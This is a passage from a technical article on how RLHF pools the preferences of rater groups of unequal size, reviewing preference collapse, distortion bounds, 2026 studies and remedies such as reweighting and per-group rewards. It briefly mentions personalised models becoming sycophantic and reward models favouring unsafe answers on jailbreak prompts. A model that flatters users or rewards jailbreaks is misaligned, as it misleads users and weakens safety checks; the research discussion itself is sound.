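| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's choices had already occurred at a ratio of 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model predicted those choices less accurately than guessing would, yet its overall accuracy was about the same as when the groups were equal in size. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

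### Preference collapse

A policy can also underrepresent a view that the reward model captures accurately. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and trace it to the reference model, which can outweigh the votes if it assigns one answer a much higher probability than the others. Suppose a majority of 69% votes for X, but the reference model gives X only a 1% chance. At a beta of 1, the trained policy then gives X 2.2% of the time.

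This result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of answers with Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, the reference model usually gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability. The reward models' preferences were much less extreme.

Length may be part of the reason. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 120-token answer is about 87 times less likely than a 100-token one. But many texts can express the same view, so a near-zero probability for one text does not mean that the view has disappeared from the policy's outputs.

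### The loss in average benefit

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much pooling can cost users on average. Each answer has a utility u for each user, between 0 and 1, and the measure is

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility of the trained policy

The paper takes the highest value of this ratio over all possible populations. In its model, each user prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))), where κ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. (The paper calls this number β, but it is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with votes from an unlimited number of users.

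If each user judges only one pair, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This is 1.08 when κ is 1 and about 2.5 when κ is 5. To see why, suppose κ is 5 and one special answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for the 20% and 0.1 for the rest. The small group almost always votes for the special answer, and the large group votes against it 62% of the time, so the overall vote is almost exactly even. The votes therefore do not reveal which answer is special, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

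Standard RL and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis, and it can exceed this minimum. When the policy can move any distance from the reference model, their distortion is at most the square of the minimum, or about 6.4 when κ is 5. When the distance is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with κ. The proof uses a dataset in which most comparisons involve an answer the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the answers the policy will choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the reference model.

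Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It replaces the single score with comparisons between policies, and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in an average vote. This guarantee covers average utility, not fairness to each group. In the 70/30 example, with no limit on the policy, Nash learning would always give X.

### Recent evidence on pooled judgements

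Three studies from 2026 examine what is lost when raters are pooled, but none trains a policy on votes from real groups of unequal size. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model, trained on part of 971 comparisons, correctly predicted 46.9% of choices by raters left out of training. Sorting the raters into three clusters and training a separate model for each raised this to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

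The paper attributes the original gap to a majority dominating two minorities, but each group had 20 raters. The results therefore show that incompatible preferences are hard to fit with one reward model, not that larger groups dominate smaller ones. The reward models were also simple logistic regressions, which may fit varied preferences less well than a full language model would.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines real disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels. The annotators also highlighted the words that influenced them. Among pairs of annotators who labelled one of these posts differently, 58% had more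 than half of their highlighted words in common, so careless reading probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements.

A classifier trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Training on the proportions of each label made almost no difference. Giving each annotator a separate output and averaging the outputs lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%, but also lowered the classifier's confidence in its mistakes about hateful and offensive posts from 0.71 to 0.50.

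Accuracy is a poor measure for this question because it counts only one label per post as correct. A classifier that had learned a minority's view would be marked wrong for predicting it. The study also lacks information about the annotators' backgrounds, and it used small BERT classifiers rather than reward models.

For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether answers were acceptable, without requiring them to choose the best one. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three judges. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the judges. A question about the year of Malaysia's independence can have two acceptable answers, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

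The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct viewpoints than it seems. The judges accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that forcing a choice can hide that a rater finds both answers acceptable. But while picking a single winner discards the other answer, a reward model would give two equally popular answers similar scores. A small beta could then turn a slight difference between those scores into a near-certain choice.

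### What the remedies would do

The next table shows how often the model's users would get the answer they would have chosen under several remedies to the 70/30 example, assuming that users have the same views as the raters.

| Method | Chance of X | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, beta 0.1 | 99.97% | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Equal weight for each group, beta 0.1 | 88% | 81% | 27% | 64% |
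| Matching the pooled vote | 69% | 65% | 39% | 57% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A separate reward for each group | X for A, Y for B | 90% | 80% | 87% |

Reweighting is the easiest method to add to existing training, but it does not stop the policy from strongly favouring one answer. Giving the groups equal weight still leaves X with 55% of the vote. Raising group B above 57% of the total weight would make Y the winner, and group A would then usually get the wrong answer. Reweighting also makes the results noisier. Raising a group from 30% to 50% of the total weight makes 1,000 votes about as informative as 840 unweighted ones. Raising a group from 3% to 50% makes them about as informative as 120, and a few unusual members of that group can determine the result.

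Xiao and colleagues propose making the policy's probability for each answer match the share of raters who prefer it. Their method replaces the KL penalty with a reward for varied answers, so that the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward. When they applied the method to all possible texts, OPT 1.3B produced nonsense. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training.

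A modified version applies the new objective only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. With Llama 2 7B at a beta of 1, it reduced the mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, but raised perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Even if the preferences matched perfectly, each user would get a random answer drawn in the right proportions, so many people in both groups would get the one they didn't want.

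Chakraborty and colleagues instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Their algorithm sorts raters into clusters, trains a reward model for each, and repeatedly updates the policy to help whichever cluster currently has the lowest average reward. They tested it on three pairs of simulated groups, comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's. In all three pairs the smaller group gained, preferring the new answers 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% after standard training on a 10:1 mixture. The larger groups also did slightly better, so these preferences cannot have been completely opposed. The test used only 50 prompts.

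This objective requires comparing reward levels between groups to decide which is worst off, but votes show only reward differences within each group, however many votes are collected. In the 70/30 example, setting each group's average reward to zero makes the model choose X half the time, while setting the reward of each group's less preferred answer to zero makes it choose X only 39% of the time. The objective also ignores group size, so a group with 1% of raters can have as much influence as one with 70%.

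A separate reward for each group gives the best results in the table because it doesn't require a compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that accounts for the user's groups, which can overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information.

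The policy requires users' group membership in both training and use, which could mean collecting sensitive information. For the same guaranteed accuracy, a group with 3% of users also requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 30%. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, the smaller group would provide only 1,800, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. If group membership barely predicts what people want, the method has no advantage in the worst case.

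Personal reward models avoid assigning people to groups. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for this approach and cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on the LaMP benchmark. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, locking people into their current values, and psychological manipulation. A model that learns to please one user could also become more sycophantic.

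Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the spread of opinion without identifying groups. In one version of their method, the reward model gives each answer an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 69% vote fits an average gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 1 with a spread of 2. The model therefore has to learn the spread from how each answer does against many others.

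One test used HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the unsafe answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. For a version that learned a distribution of scores, the figure was 32.1% using the average score and 13.4% using the score at the first percentile. With the first-percentile score, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

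Judging answers by a low percentile of their scores favours answers that few people strongly dislike. An answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a first-percentile score of −1.3, while a bland answer with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has one of about 0. This can prevent harm, but it would not give a minority the answer it most wants. The experiment tested conflicting instructions to raters rather than conflicts between social groups. Keeping disagreement in the data does not guarantee that a model will represent it, as the toxicity experiments by Ali and colleagues also suggest.

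### Hostile preferences

Some minority preferences should not have more influence. If answer Y in the 70/30 example insulted people, the worst-off-group objective would train the model to insult everyone half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Yet in their example, low-income students are hurt because a standard reward model tends to discount strong preferences.

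A separate reward for each group would limit the insults to users who wanted them, but it would not protect other people from propaganda or harassment that those users requested. The effects might also spread to other groups, because a policy that serves several groups uses the same network for all of them, and training on narrow harmful data can change a model's behaviour far beyond the original subject.

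Majority rule is not a reliable safeguard either. On LMArena, users often voted for toxic answers over refusals, and this hostile preference was the more common one. Whether a preference should count depends more on who would be harmed by satisfying it than on how many people share it. A preference for shorter answers mainly affects the person who holds it, so a separate reward can satisfy it with little harm to others. Gârbacea therefore proposes personalisation within safety limits that apply to every user.

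Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to combine raters' judgments depends on why developers consult them. If raters are only applying the developers' policy to new cases, the developers can overrule them. If raters provide evidence about a fact, expertise matters and a majority vote may be reasonable. If they provide evidence about a community's standards, developers should record how opinion is divided. Raters could also have some authority to decide, provided that they represent the public and the developers agree to be bound by their decisions. Majority rule is then a natural default, though fairness may require giving some groups more weight.

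Coyne recommends using a different procedure for each quality. A developer could set a firm rule against threats, consult experts on medical accuracy, and let users choose the tone. The hardest cases would be those where people disagree about the limit itself, as HateXplain's annotators disagreed about when offensive language becomes hateful.
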